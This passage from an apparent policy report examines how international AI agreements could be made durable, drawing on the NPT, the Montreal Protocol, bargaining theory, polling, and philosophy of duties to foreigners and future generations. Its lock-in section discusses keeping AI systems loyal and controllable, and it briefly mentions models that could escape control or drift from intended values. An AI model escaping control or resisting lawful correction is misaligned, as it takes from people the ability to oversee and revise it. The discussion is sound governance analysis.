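The NPT also lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had found discrepancies in its records as early as 1992, but other governments could not agree on a response strong enough to stop it. Iran remained a member and came under attack anyway. A government comparing the two might conclude that it is safer to leave and build a bomb quickly than to stay under inspection.

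Even so, the treaty has outlasted the Soviet Union and every government that negotiated it. John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that there could be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and today there are nine. American security guarantees are part of the reason, because allies such as Japan and South Korea could rely on American weapons instead of building their own.

### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful of these agreements began with modest demands. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer from CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. They agreed to halve CFC use by the end of the 1990s. Scientists were still working out how much damage CFCs did, so the negotiators made the limits easy to change. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limit on any chemical the treaty already covers, and the new limit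 binds every member without further ratification. Within five years, the members agreed to end nearly all CFC production in richer countries by 1996.

The protocol also discouraged countries from staying out by requiring members to stop trading CFCs, and some products containing them, with countries that did not join. China and India still did not join at first, since they wanted cheap refrigerators and had done little of the damage. In 1990 the richer members created a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, and gave developing countries about ten more years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion of projects, and every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

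Industry support helped too. The American company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, opposed controls until 1986. It changed its position partly because it expected to sell the replacements and did not want American rules that didn't apply to its foreign competitors. Once companies had invested in new chemicals, they had reason to want other countries to keep the ban. In 2018, monitoring stations showed that someone was making a banned CFC again, and scientists traced much of it to eastern China. Chinese authorities took action, and emissions soon fell. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

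AI lacks several of the advantages that the treaty on CFCs had. CFCs had affordable substitutes, but there is no harmless substitute for a more capable AI model. Air monitoring stations could detect violations on another continent. The United States also expected the benefits of fewer skin cancers to far exceed the cost of new refrigerants, so it might have cut its own CFCs without a treaty.

### Why lasting agreements are hard to reach

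Governments have more to lose by cheating on an AI agreement if they expect to deal with one another for decades. Fearon accepts this but points out that a longer agreement also gives them reason to hold out for better terms, because the terms matter more.

Suppose an agreement between two states, A and B, would produce benefits of 10 a year, split 6 to 4, and both want the larger share. The better terms are worth an extra 2 a year, which comes to 4 if the agreement will last two years and 40 if it will last twenty. Each year without an agreement, A loses the 4 it could have had by giving in. A should therefore hold out for at most one year over the short agreement, but for up to ten years over the long one. B can make the same calculation, so each may wait a long time for the other to give in.

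Fearon thinks this explains the early Cold War better than fear of cheating does. He cites evidence that the Eisenhower administration preferred an arms race it expected to win, whether or not it could check Soviet compliance. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Soviet distrust of inspections was also an obstacle. When an American diplomat denied that inspectors would spy, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev replied that they could no more resist it than a mouse could resist cheese. In 1963 the two countries agreed to stop testing bombs in the atmosphere, where each could detect the other's tests without inspectors.

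Trade talks follow a similar pattern. In 1967 the governments in one GATT round made their main concessions only shortly before the American president's authority to negotiate ran out. Deadlines the negotiators set themselves had much less effect. Fearon presents these cases as a first check of his theory rather than a full test, because he had no good way to measure how much each government valued the future.

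He also notes that talks among many countries may go faster, because a government that holds out too long risks being left out of the agreement. Canada or Brazil would have to worry about this in talks on AI standards, but the United States and China would not, because a limit on frontier training would achieve little if either stayed out.

### Agreements that can change

The easiest way to reduce the stakes is to begin with a short, renewable agreement. Governments unsure who will lead in AI five years from now can then accept terms they would never accept for fifty years. But very short terms discourage anyone from relying on the agreement. The two-month extensions of the minerals truce have had this effect on magnet buyers. A term of about five years might be long enough to hire inspectors and build equipment. The NPT's experience suggests that the agreement should expire unless its members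 renew it, so that countries that have given something up can insist that the others keep their side. The risk is that it expires during a crisis, when governments most need it.

A limit on training compute would have to fall regularly as developers learned to do more with less, so the agreement would need an easy way to change it, as the Montreal Protocol has. If every reduction needed a vote in the US Senate, the limit would always be out of date. The United States and China would probably refuse to let other countries outvote them, but they could agree in advance on a formula that lowers the limit each year unless both object.

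Agreements also last longer if a government can suspend a rule without leaving. Suppose that, because of a crisis, complying with a rule would cost a government 12 this year, while staying in the agreement would bring it benefits worth 9 over the following years. If it can only comply or leave, it will leave. If it can suspend the rule for a year by paying 5 in compensation, it will pay and stay, because it will be 4 better off than if it left. The compensation has to be high enough that governments don't suspend rules whenever they are inconvenient. This could work for a duty to report AI incidents or to accept a common test. It would be dangerous for a limit on training, because a year of unrestricted training might give one country a lasting lead.

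The notice period for leaving matters for the same reason. Under the limit of 10²⁷ calculations discussed earlier, a developer with 100,000 chips needs about 116 days to reach the limit. If a country could withdraw on three months' notice, as under the NPT, the developer could start training the day its government gave notice. The training run would still be under the limit when the notice expired, and would pass it about 26 days later without having broken the agreement. A one-year notice period, with inspectors in place throughout, would give other governments more time to respond.

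Incentives can persuade countries to join an agreement, but they keep countries in only if they continue. The Marshall Plan ended after four years, but by then Europe had other reasons to cooperate. The ozone fund paid for new factories that owners had no reason to tear down. Access to American models or computing power could help keep middle powers in, since they would lose it if they left. For China, the obvious incentive is access to advanced chips, which would also make it a stronger rival if it later broke the agreement. Washington could release the chips in small batches, each after a successful inspection, so that neither side had to trust the other with much.

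An international rule is most likely to survive a change of government when people at home would lose money if the new government dropped it. For AI, these people might include companies that test models, insurers that use the results and exporters that need other countries to recognise their certificates. Banks and hospitals would want to keep a system that warned them about stray AI agents. A cap on frontier training would have fewer such supporters and some very rich opponents, including chipmakers and any laboratory that thought it could win a race.

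### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Many AI proposals borrow from nuclear agreements, but the two technologies differ in ways that affect how long an agreement could last. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and for decades inspectors have used a figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium per bomb. No compute limit could stay fixed for that long. Anyone who steals a model's weights can also copy them. A nuclear explosion is easy to detect, while a successful training run may leave no sign outside the data centre.

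Hatz lists other differences that critics have raised. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies do much of the research, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it helps show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. One study in the review finds that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries getting the bomb. The United States and China have no shared view of what a stable balance in AI would look like. Another study finds that countries have struggled to share complex nuclear safety technology without a lot of trust, because sharing it reveals how their weapons work. Sharing methods for controlling advanced AI could have the same drawback.

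In the collection by Kreps and colleagues for RAND and Perry World House, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why ordinary arms control suits AI badly. An inspector can usually tell a missile from a car, but a military AI system may be almost identical to a civilian one, so inspectors would have to look deep into both the armed forces and private companies. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems easier to recognise, for example by giving them watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join because governments would pay more for approved systems and shut other suppliers out of valuable markets.

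Such a cartel would have the paying supporters that help agreements last. But it would cover only part of the danger, since a civilian model can also escape control or help someone make a weapon. Its members might also use the standards to keep out competitors. And a government that wanted to hide a military system could leave off the watermark, so the scheme would still need a way to catch cheats.

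### Public opinion

Voters could help an AI agreement survive a change of government if enough of them wanted to keep it. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology policy group, asked 3,128 American adults to choose between two priorities. Eighty percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Nine percent wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules.

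That is a large majority against racing regardless of the consequences, but the question did not mention China. Some people who would accept slower progress might change their minds if they thought a rival would use the time to get ahead. The question also combined safety with data security, which people may want for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI.

Support for stronger limits is also high. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The figure combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban, and they might disagree about a treaty that offered only one of these. In Britain, a YouGov poll of 2,344 adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, another campaign group,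 found that 60 percent favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans.

People in other countries may care who regulates AI, so an agreement that Washington and Beijing designed alone might win less support abroad than one in which Europe had a visible part. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 people in 25 countries whether they trusted different powers to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53 percent trusted the European Union, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China.

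None of these questions tested whether people would accept a specific burden, such as higher prices or foreign inspectors in American data centres, in return for Chinese compliance. Opinion on a real treaty could be quite different once opponents campaigned against it. Organised interests may also count for more than a broad majority that seldom votes on the subject. In 2022 the US Senate approved an amendment to the Montreal Protocol by 69 votes to 27, with strong support from American manufacturers that had already invested in the replacement chemicals. An AI treaty would need similar support from companies that now mostly profit from moving fast. Some might support limits that also bound their competitors, as Anthropic's chief executive has said he would.

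## How could the balance be justified to later generations?

Voters and companies can sustain an AI agreement, but most of the people it would affect are foreigners or not yet born. They have no say in how much a government spends on its own lead in AI and how much on rules that protect everyone. To justify its choice to them, a government has to decide how much their interests count compared with those of its current citizens.

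### What may a government do for its own citizens?

Most people believe they owe more to some people than to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* contrasts these duties, such as those to friends or fellow citizens, with the duties everyone has towards everyone else. In *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots* (2005), the British political philosopher David Miller argues that special duties arise in groups that are valuable in themselves and do not rest on injustice. He thinks nations qualify, partly because a shared identity helps people run a democracy and look after one another. A government may therefore put its own citizens first, as long as it respects foreigners' human rights and treats them fairly. In *National responsibility and global justice* (2008), Miller adds that basic human rights need protection everywhere, although nations remain responsible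 for their collective decisions.

Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, instead compares states to lifeguards. Everyone on a crowded beach has a duty to help a drowning swimmer, but a hundred rescuers would get in one another's way, so it works better to appoint a lifeguard. Goodin thinks each state similarly looks after its own citizens because dividing the work is the best way to meet duties that everyone has to everyone. If a state cannot protect its people, or people have no state, the responsibility returns to all other states.

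Goodin also points out that international law often protects foreigners better than citizens. A state could conscript its own people but not visitors, and could let a factory's fumes damage property at home but not across the border. American law at the time set a $560 million cap on what a nuclear operator would owe after an accident. If the Fermi reactor in Detroit had polluted Canada, the cap would not have limited what Canadians could recover. Goodin treats the law as a rough guide to settled moral views. This is a weak point in the argument, because governments have often broken these rules.

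Pogge explains in *Cosmopolitanism* that cosmopolitans count every human being equally and expect everyone, not only a person's compatriots, to do so. They need not favour a world state, since they can judge institutions by how well they secure everyone's human rights and may find that separate countries do this best. They can also want fair global rules and still favour family and neighbours within them. But Pogge argues in *The bounds of nationalism* (1996) that priority for compatriots has limits and does not justify the existing inequalities between countries.

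Suppose a rich country can buy AI tutors for its own schools or, for the same money, for three times as many children in a poor country. Miller would let it choose its own schools if the other children's basic rights were secure. Goodin would want richer states to help if those children's own government lacked the means to look after them. Pogge would look first at the trade and financial rules that helped make the poor country so much poorer.

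The three philosophers disagree much less about policies that harm foreigners. McMahan's *The Limits of National Partiality* explains why. Parents may buy their own child an expensive present instead of helping poorer children, and most people think they may rescue their own child before two strangers. But they may not kill a stranger's child to save two of their own. Partiality has the most scope in handing out benefits and the least in causing harm. McMahan thinks fellow citizens have a weaker claim to partiality than family members do, so a government has less room to favor its citizens than a parent has to favor a child.

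An AI race falls largely on the harmful side of this line. If an American project has a 1 percent chance of causing a worldwide disaster, about 96 percent of the people who bear that risk live outside the United States. The American government could answer that it is defending the country against China. That might justify imposing risks on China, but not on Brazil or Kenya, which threaten nobody. To justify the race to them, the government would have to show that it made them safer too, for instance by preventing a more reckless project. Keeping the best models for American hospitals is much easier to defend, at least on Miller's view.

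### What do the living owe to people not yet born?

In 1790 the British politician Edmund Burke described the state as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. The United Nations University's *Alternative approaches to intergenerational equity* quotes his reason, that even many generations cannot achieve the partnership's aims. Burke was attacking the French Revolution and wanted people to be slow to tear down what they had inherited. His description gives later generations a claim on the present one, but does not settle how much to leave them.

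In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls tried to settle how much each generation should save for later ones by asking what people would choose if they did not know which generation they belonged to. His just savings principle requires each generation to hand on fair institutions and enough capital to maintain them. Poor generations should save little and richer ones more. The duty to add wealth ends once fair institutions are secure. One difficulty is that the people making this choice all live at the same time. Their ancestors have already saved or failed to save, so they would lose nothing by agreeing to save nothing themselves. Rawls at first assumed that they cared about their descendants. He later had them choose a principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

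On this account, if a country has fair institutions, its government's first duty to later generations is to keep those institutions working. So the government can't justify a dangerous AI race by promising to make its citizens' great-grandchildren richer.

In *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law* (2008), Edith Brown Weiss also imagines a generation that doesn't know its place in time, and derives three duties from it. Conservation of options means preserving enough natural and cultural diversity for later people to solve their own problems. Conservation of quality means that each generation leaves the planet in no worse condition than they found it. Conservation of access means giving everyone fair use of what earlier generations left. Because nobody can predict what later people will value, these duties don't depend on such predictions.

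A trustee can preserve the quality of an inheritance while reducing the options it offers. The United Nations University gives the example of a trust fund that holds shares in two energy companies and a computer company. If the trustee moves everything into one good oil company, the fund may be worth as much as before, but it will be much less diverse. A world that ran on one country's AI could similarly be rich and well governed for decades, yet have nothing to turn to if that country's government became corrupt.

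The duties Brown Weiss proposed for the environment can conflict when applied to AI. Publishing a model's weights gives people everywhere access to it, including those in countries that could never afford to build one. But publication is irreversible, so it also removes later generations' option to withhold the weights.

### The non-identity problem

All these duties seem to assume that a bad policy makes later people worse off than they would have been. The British philosopher Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) why it often doesn't. Suppose a government chooses between racing ahead with AI and slowing down for twenty years. The choice affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. A child conceived a month later would come from a different egg and sperm, and so be a different person. After a century or two, hardly anyone alive would have existed under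 the other policy. If the race leaves a poorer and more dangerous world, people born in 2200 whose lives are worth living cannot complain that it harmed them, because without it they would never have been born.

Parfit still saw an objection to what the government had done. He thought that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. So a world of 10 billion people with a quality of life of 9 is better than one with 10 billion different people at 6, even though nobody is worse off in the second. But this principle only covers cases where the numbers are the same. Adding up everyone's well-being would also cover cases where they differ, but it would make 100 billion people at a quality of life of 1 better than 10 billion at 9, since 100 is more than 90. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion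 and spent decades looking for a theory that avoided it.

Other philosophers say that a policy can harm people by leaving them below a decent minimum, even if they would not otherwise exist. This explains why it is wrong to leave people in misery, but not why it is wrong to leave them comfortable when they could have been much better off. Others appeal to rights, arguing that whoever is born in 2200 will have a right to clean water, which a government today can make impossible to respect. Critics reply that someone who is glad to be alive might waive that right. Brown Weiss avoids the difficulty by giving rights to generations as groups, whoever their members turn out to be. Her reply suits her three duties, but it requires people to accept that a group can have a grievance when none of its members does.

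The non-identity problem matters less for AI than for slower dangers such as nuclear waste, because an AI disaster in the next few decades would mostly hurt people who already exist. Many children born in 2026 will still be alive in 2100. The problem applies mainly to lasting arrangements, such as a government that no later generation could remove.

### What is a distant harm worth today?

Governments usually compare present costs with future benefits by discounting, which means reducing the value of a future sum by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At a discount rate of r, a harm of $1 billion in 100 years counts as $1 billion divided by (1 + r)¹⁰⁰ today.

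| Discount rate | Value today of a $1 billion harm in 100 years | Deaths in 100 years that count as much as one today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | about $370 million | 2.7 |
| 3 percent | about $52 million | 19 |
| 5 percent | about $7.6 million | 132 |

A safety rule that costs $100 million today and prevents this harm is well worth the money at a discount rate of 1 percent, but a waste of money at 3 or 5 percent. The last column discounts lives at the same rates, which many economists refuse to do.

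Economists often build the rate from a formula named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the growth of income per person, and η measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If later people are richer, an extra dollar will do them less good, which is a reason to discount it. The remaining term, δ, discounts later people's well-being simply because it comes later. Ramsey called this "ethically indefensible" in 1928.

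Two well-known studies of climate change show how much these choices matter. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government set δ at 0.1 percent, to allow for the chance that humanity might not survive, and η at 1. With growth of 1.3 percent, his discount rate was 1.4 percent. The American economist William Nordhaus set δ at 1.5 percent and η at 2. With growth of 2 percent, his rate was 5.5 percent. The billion-dollar harm is worth about $249 million at Stern's rate and $4.7 million at Nordhaus's. Growth can be forecast, but δ and η depend partly on how much weight people think the living should give to their descendants and to the poor.

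Nordhaus chose values that roughly matched the returns people earn on investments. A good argument for this is that $7.6 million invested at 5 percent would grow to $1 billion in a century, enough to pay for the damage. But someone has to invest the money, keep it safe for a hundred years and give it to the people who were harmed. No fund could compensate anyone for human extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

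Uncertainty about the right discount rate is a reason to use a low one for distant harms. If 1 and 5 percent are equally likely to be right, the average present value of the harm is about $189 million, which corresponds to a single rate of 1.7 percent, not the 3 percent average of the two rates. The American economist Martin Weitzman developed this argument, and in 2003 the British Treasury adopted rates that are lower for more distant years.

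AI makes the formula harder to use because it could change the growth rate. If AI makes people much richer, a high discount rate is reasonable for ordinary costs and benefits. But if a disaster shrinks incomes by 1 percent a year, then with δ at 0.1 and η at 2, the discount rate becomes −1.9 percent, and a dollar's worth of later harm counts for more than a dollar today. A government would therefore be wrong to use growth forecasts that assume a successful AI boom to discount the damage from a failed one.

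### Could an arrangement last for millions of years?

Discounting works badly for harms that never end. Lock-in is a state of affairs that later people would find very hard to change. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any set of values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

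They first argue that people have always passed on their values imperfectly, but computers can store an AI system exactly. If each copy of a file has a 1 percent chance of an error at a given point, the chance that most copies are wrong there is about 0.03 percent with three copies and about 0.001 percent with five. With copies in many places, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. An institution could consult such a system whenever its founders' wishes were unclear.

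The institution would also need loyal staff. Officials and soldiers have ambitions of their own, but AI systems could do all their work. To stop the systems' values from drifting, the institution could regularly restart them from the original version, or put difficult decisions to many copies and follow the majority. Finally, it would have to survive its enemies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution with unchallenged military and economic power could watch everyone closely enough to stop rivals from arming.

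They then consider what ended earlier regimes. Hitler's "thousand-year" Reich lasted twelve years because other countries defeated it. Other regimes fell to rebellions that their own soldiers joined or allowed, or changed course when a leader died. A world power with an AI army would have no foreign enemies and no soldiers to change sides, and its rulers might not die. Ending ageing may matter less than it seems, since one analysis they cite found that it would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer.

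Finnveden and colleagues claim that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. They are confident that values could be stored and fairly confident that the institution could be defended, but less sure that AI systems could be kept loyal. Nobody yet knows how to give such systems exactly the intended goals, and people seem to store their values as a mix of habits and intuitions that experience can change. If AGI does the same, its values may drift too. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky had earlier named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that this century could shape the very long future, partly because no detailed technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of that detail, but its claims can't be tested yet because AGI of the kind it assumes does not exist.

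Later writers have partly moved away from the idea of a single permanent regime. *What is lock-in?* compares several definitions, including one that counts something as locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. William MacAskill argued in 2025 that several developments this century could have lasting effects without settling everything at once. On either view, a government should worry about arrangements that would last for centuries, even if it seems far-fetched that they could last a million years.

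Lock-in could happen if one country gained a decisive strategic advantage and never gave it up. But Finnveden and colleagues most directly discuss a case in which most of the world's powers agree to set up a common institution and give it the means to defend itself. Such an institution could lock in bad rules as firmly as a conqueror could. For example, it might permanently ban a useful line of research or protect its founding governments from their own citizens.

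Long before AI, Immanuel Kant feared that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy, and Rawls cited him when rejecting a world state. Pogge replies that Kant was writing about an empire built by conquest and in theory preferred a peaceful world republic. The United States and the European Union have since shown that different levels of government can share power. This is a good answer to the claim that world government must be despotic. But Americans and Europeans can compare their governments with others and move abroad, which nobody could do under a single world authority. Members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and freer.

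AI could also solve the commitment problem in a dangerous way. Rivals that do not trust each other's successors could build and arm AI systems to enforce a compromise. This would stop later governments from cheating, but it would also stop later generations from changing the compromise if they came to disagree with it.

### Should the dead bind the living?

In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, Thomas Jefferson objected to binding later generations. He began from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it without damaging it, and that the dead have no rights over it (*Extract from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*). According to a Coursera course on Jefferson, he reckoned that a generation lasted nineteen years and proposed that public debts, laws and even constitutions should last no longer.

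Madison thought this impractical. According to the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, he argued that the living benefit from improvements made by the dead and owe something in return. He added that if every law expired at once, people would fight over what came next and be reluctant to invest. Both men's arguments partly apply to AI. A safety agreement has to last long enough for people to rely on it, but one that could never end would force later generations to live with its mistakes.

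A common answer is that present people should favour arrangements that later people can revise. Although revision has its own risks, this approach suits people who don't know what their descendants will value. It also avoids much of the non-identity problem, because it leaves the choice to whoever exists later.

Suppose an arrangement has a 70 percent chance of being good, with a value of 10 to the next generation, and a 30 percent chance of being bad, with a value of −10. If nobody can change it, its expected value is 4. Now suppose the next generation can change it. If it is bad, they replace it with one worth 5. If it is good, there is a one-in-five chance that they foolishly scrap it and get nothing. The expected value rises to 7.1. But if scrapping a good arrangement causes a disaster with a value of −100, the expected value falls to −6.9, and they would be better off with no power to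 change it. The fixed arrangement becomes better once the disaster is worse than about −22.

A few rules should be very hard to change, above all those that stop one generation from taking away the next one's choices. Germany's parliament, for example, can amend most of the constitution by a two-thirds vote, but no majority can legally remove its protection of human dignity or democracy. A rule against handing permanent control of armed AI to one government, or to one world body, could have similar protection. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest that an institution might usefully resist change from all but a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. They also warn that building such an institution could require the same methods as locking in a particular ideology.

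A right to revise is also of little use if nobody can exercise it. A treaty may have a review clause, but if AI systems run the inspections, write the reports and command the police, delegates may have no independent way to tell whether the treaty is working. To revise it, later generations would need human experts, rival sources of information and AI systems that comply with lawful changes.

This standard counts against a permanent American or Chinese monopoly on advanced AI, because foreigners could never vote it out, and against a world body with its own AI army. It counts much less against inspections, incident reports and limits on training that several governments manage together and can renegotiate. It does not rule out a national lead. A country that is ahead for a few years, with working courts and elections, leaves later people more choices than one that uses its lead to make itself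 impossible to challenge.

### The UN Declaration on Future Generations

Governments have already made promises to later generations. World leaders adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) at a summit in New York that September. It is annexed to a General Assembly resolution, which makes it a political commitment rather than a treaty. The United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), from March, mentioned "our obligations to future generations", while the adopted text refers to "our pledge".

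The pledges cover peace, poverty, the environment, migration, health and education, among other things. They do not name AI, but governments promise to use new technologies and reduce their risks through "effective, inclusive and equitable governance at all levels". The more specific promises on AI are in the Global Digital Compact, another annex to the same resolution, which led to the UN's scientific panel and its dialogue on AI governance.

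Governments also agreed to use forecasts and impact assessments more, and to develop measures of progress that go beyond economic output. They will review the declaration at a high-level meeting during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2028, with a report from the secretary-general. But they set no limits, provided no money and created no way to enforce their promises. They only took note of a proposal for a special envoy to speak for future generations.

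The declaration does not call on any government to slow an AI project or share a discovery. It also does not set a discount rate. A government could assess a new AI policy at a rate of 5 percent a year and still keep its pledge, even though at that rate a death in 2126 counts as less than a hundredth of a death today.
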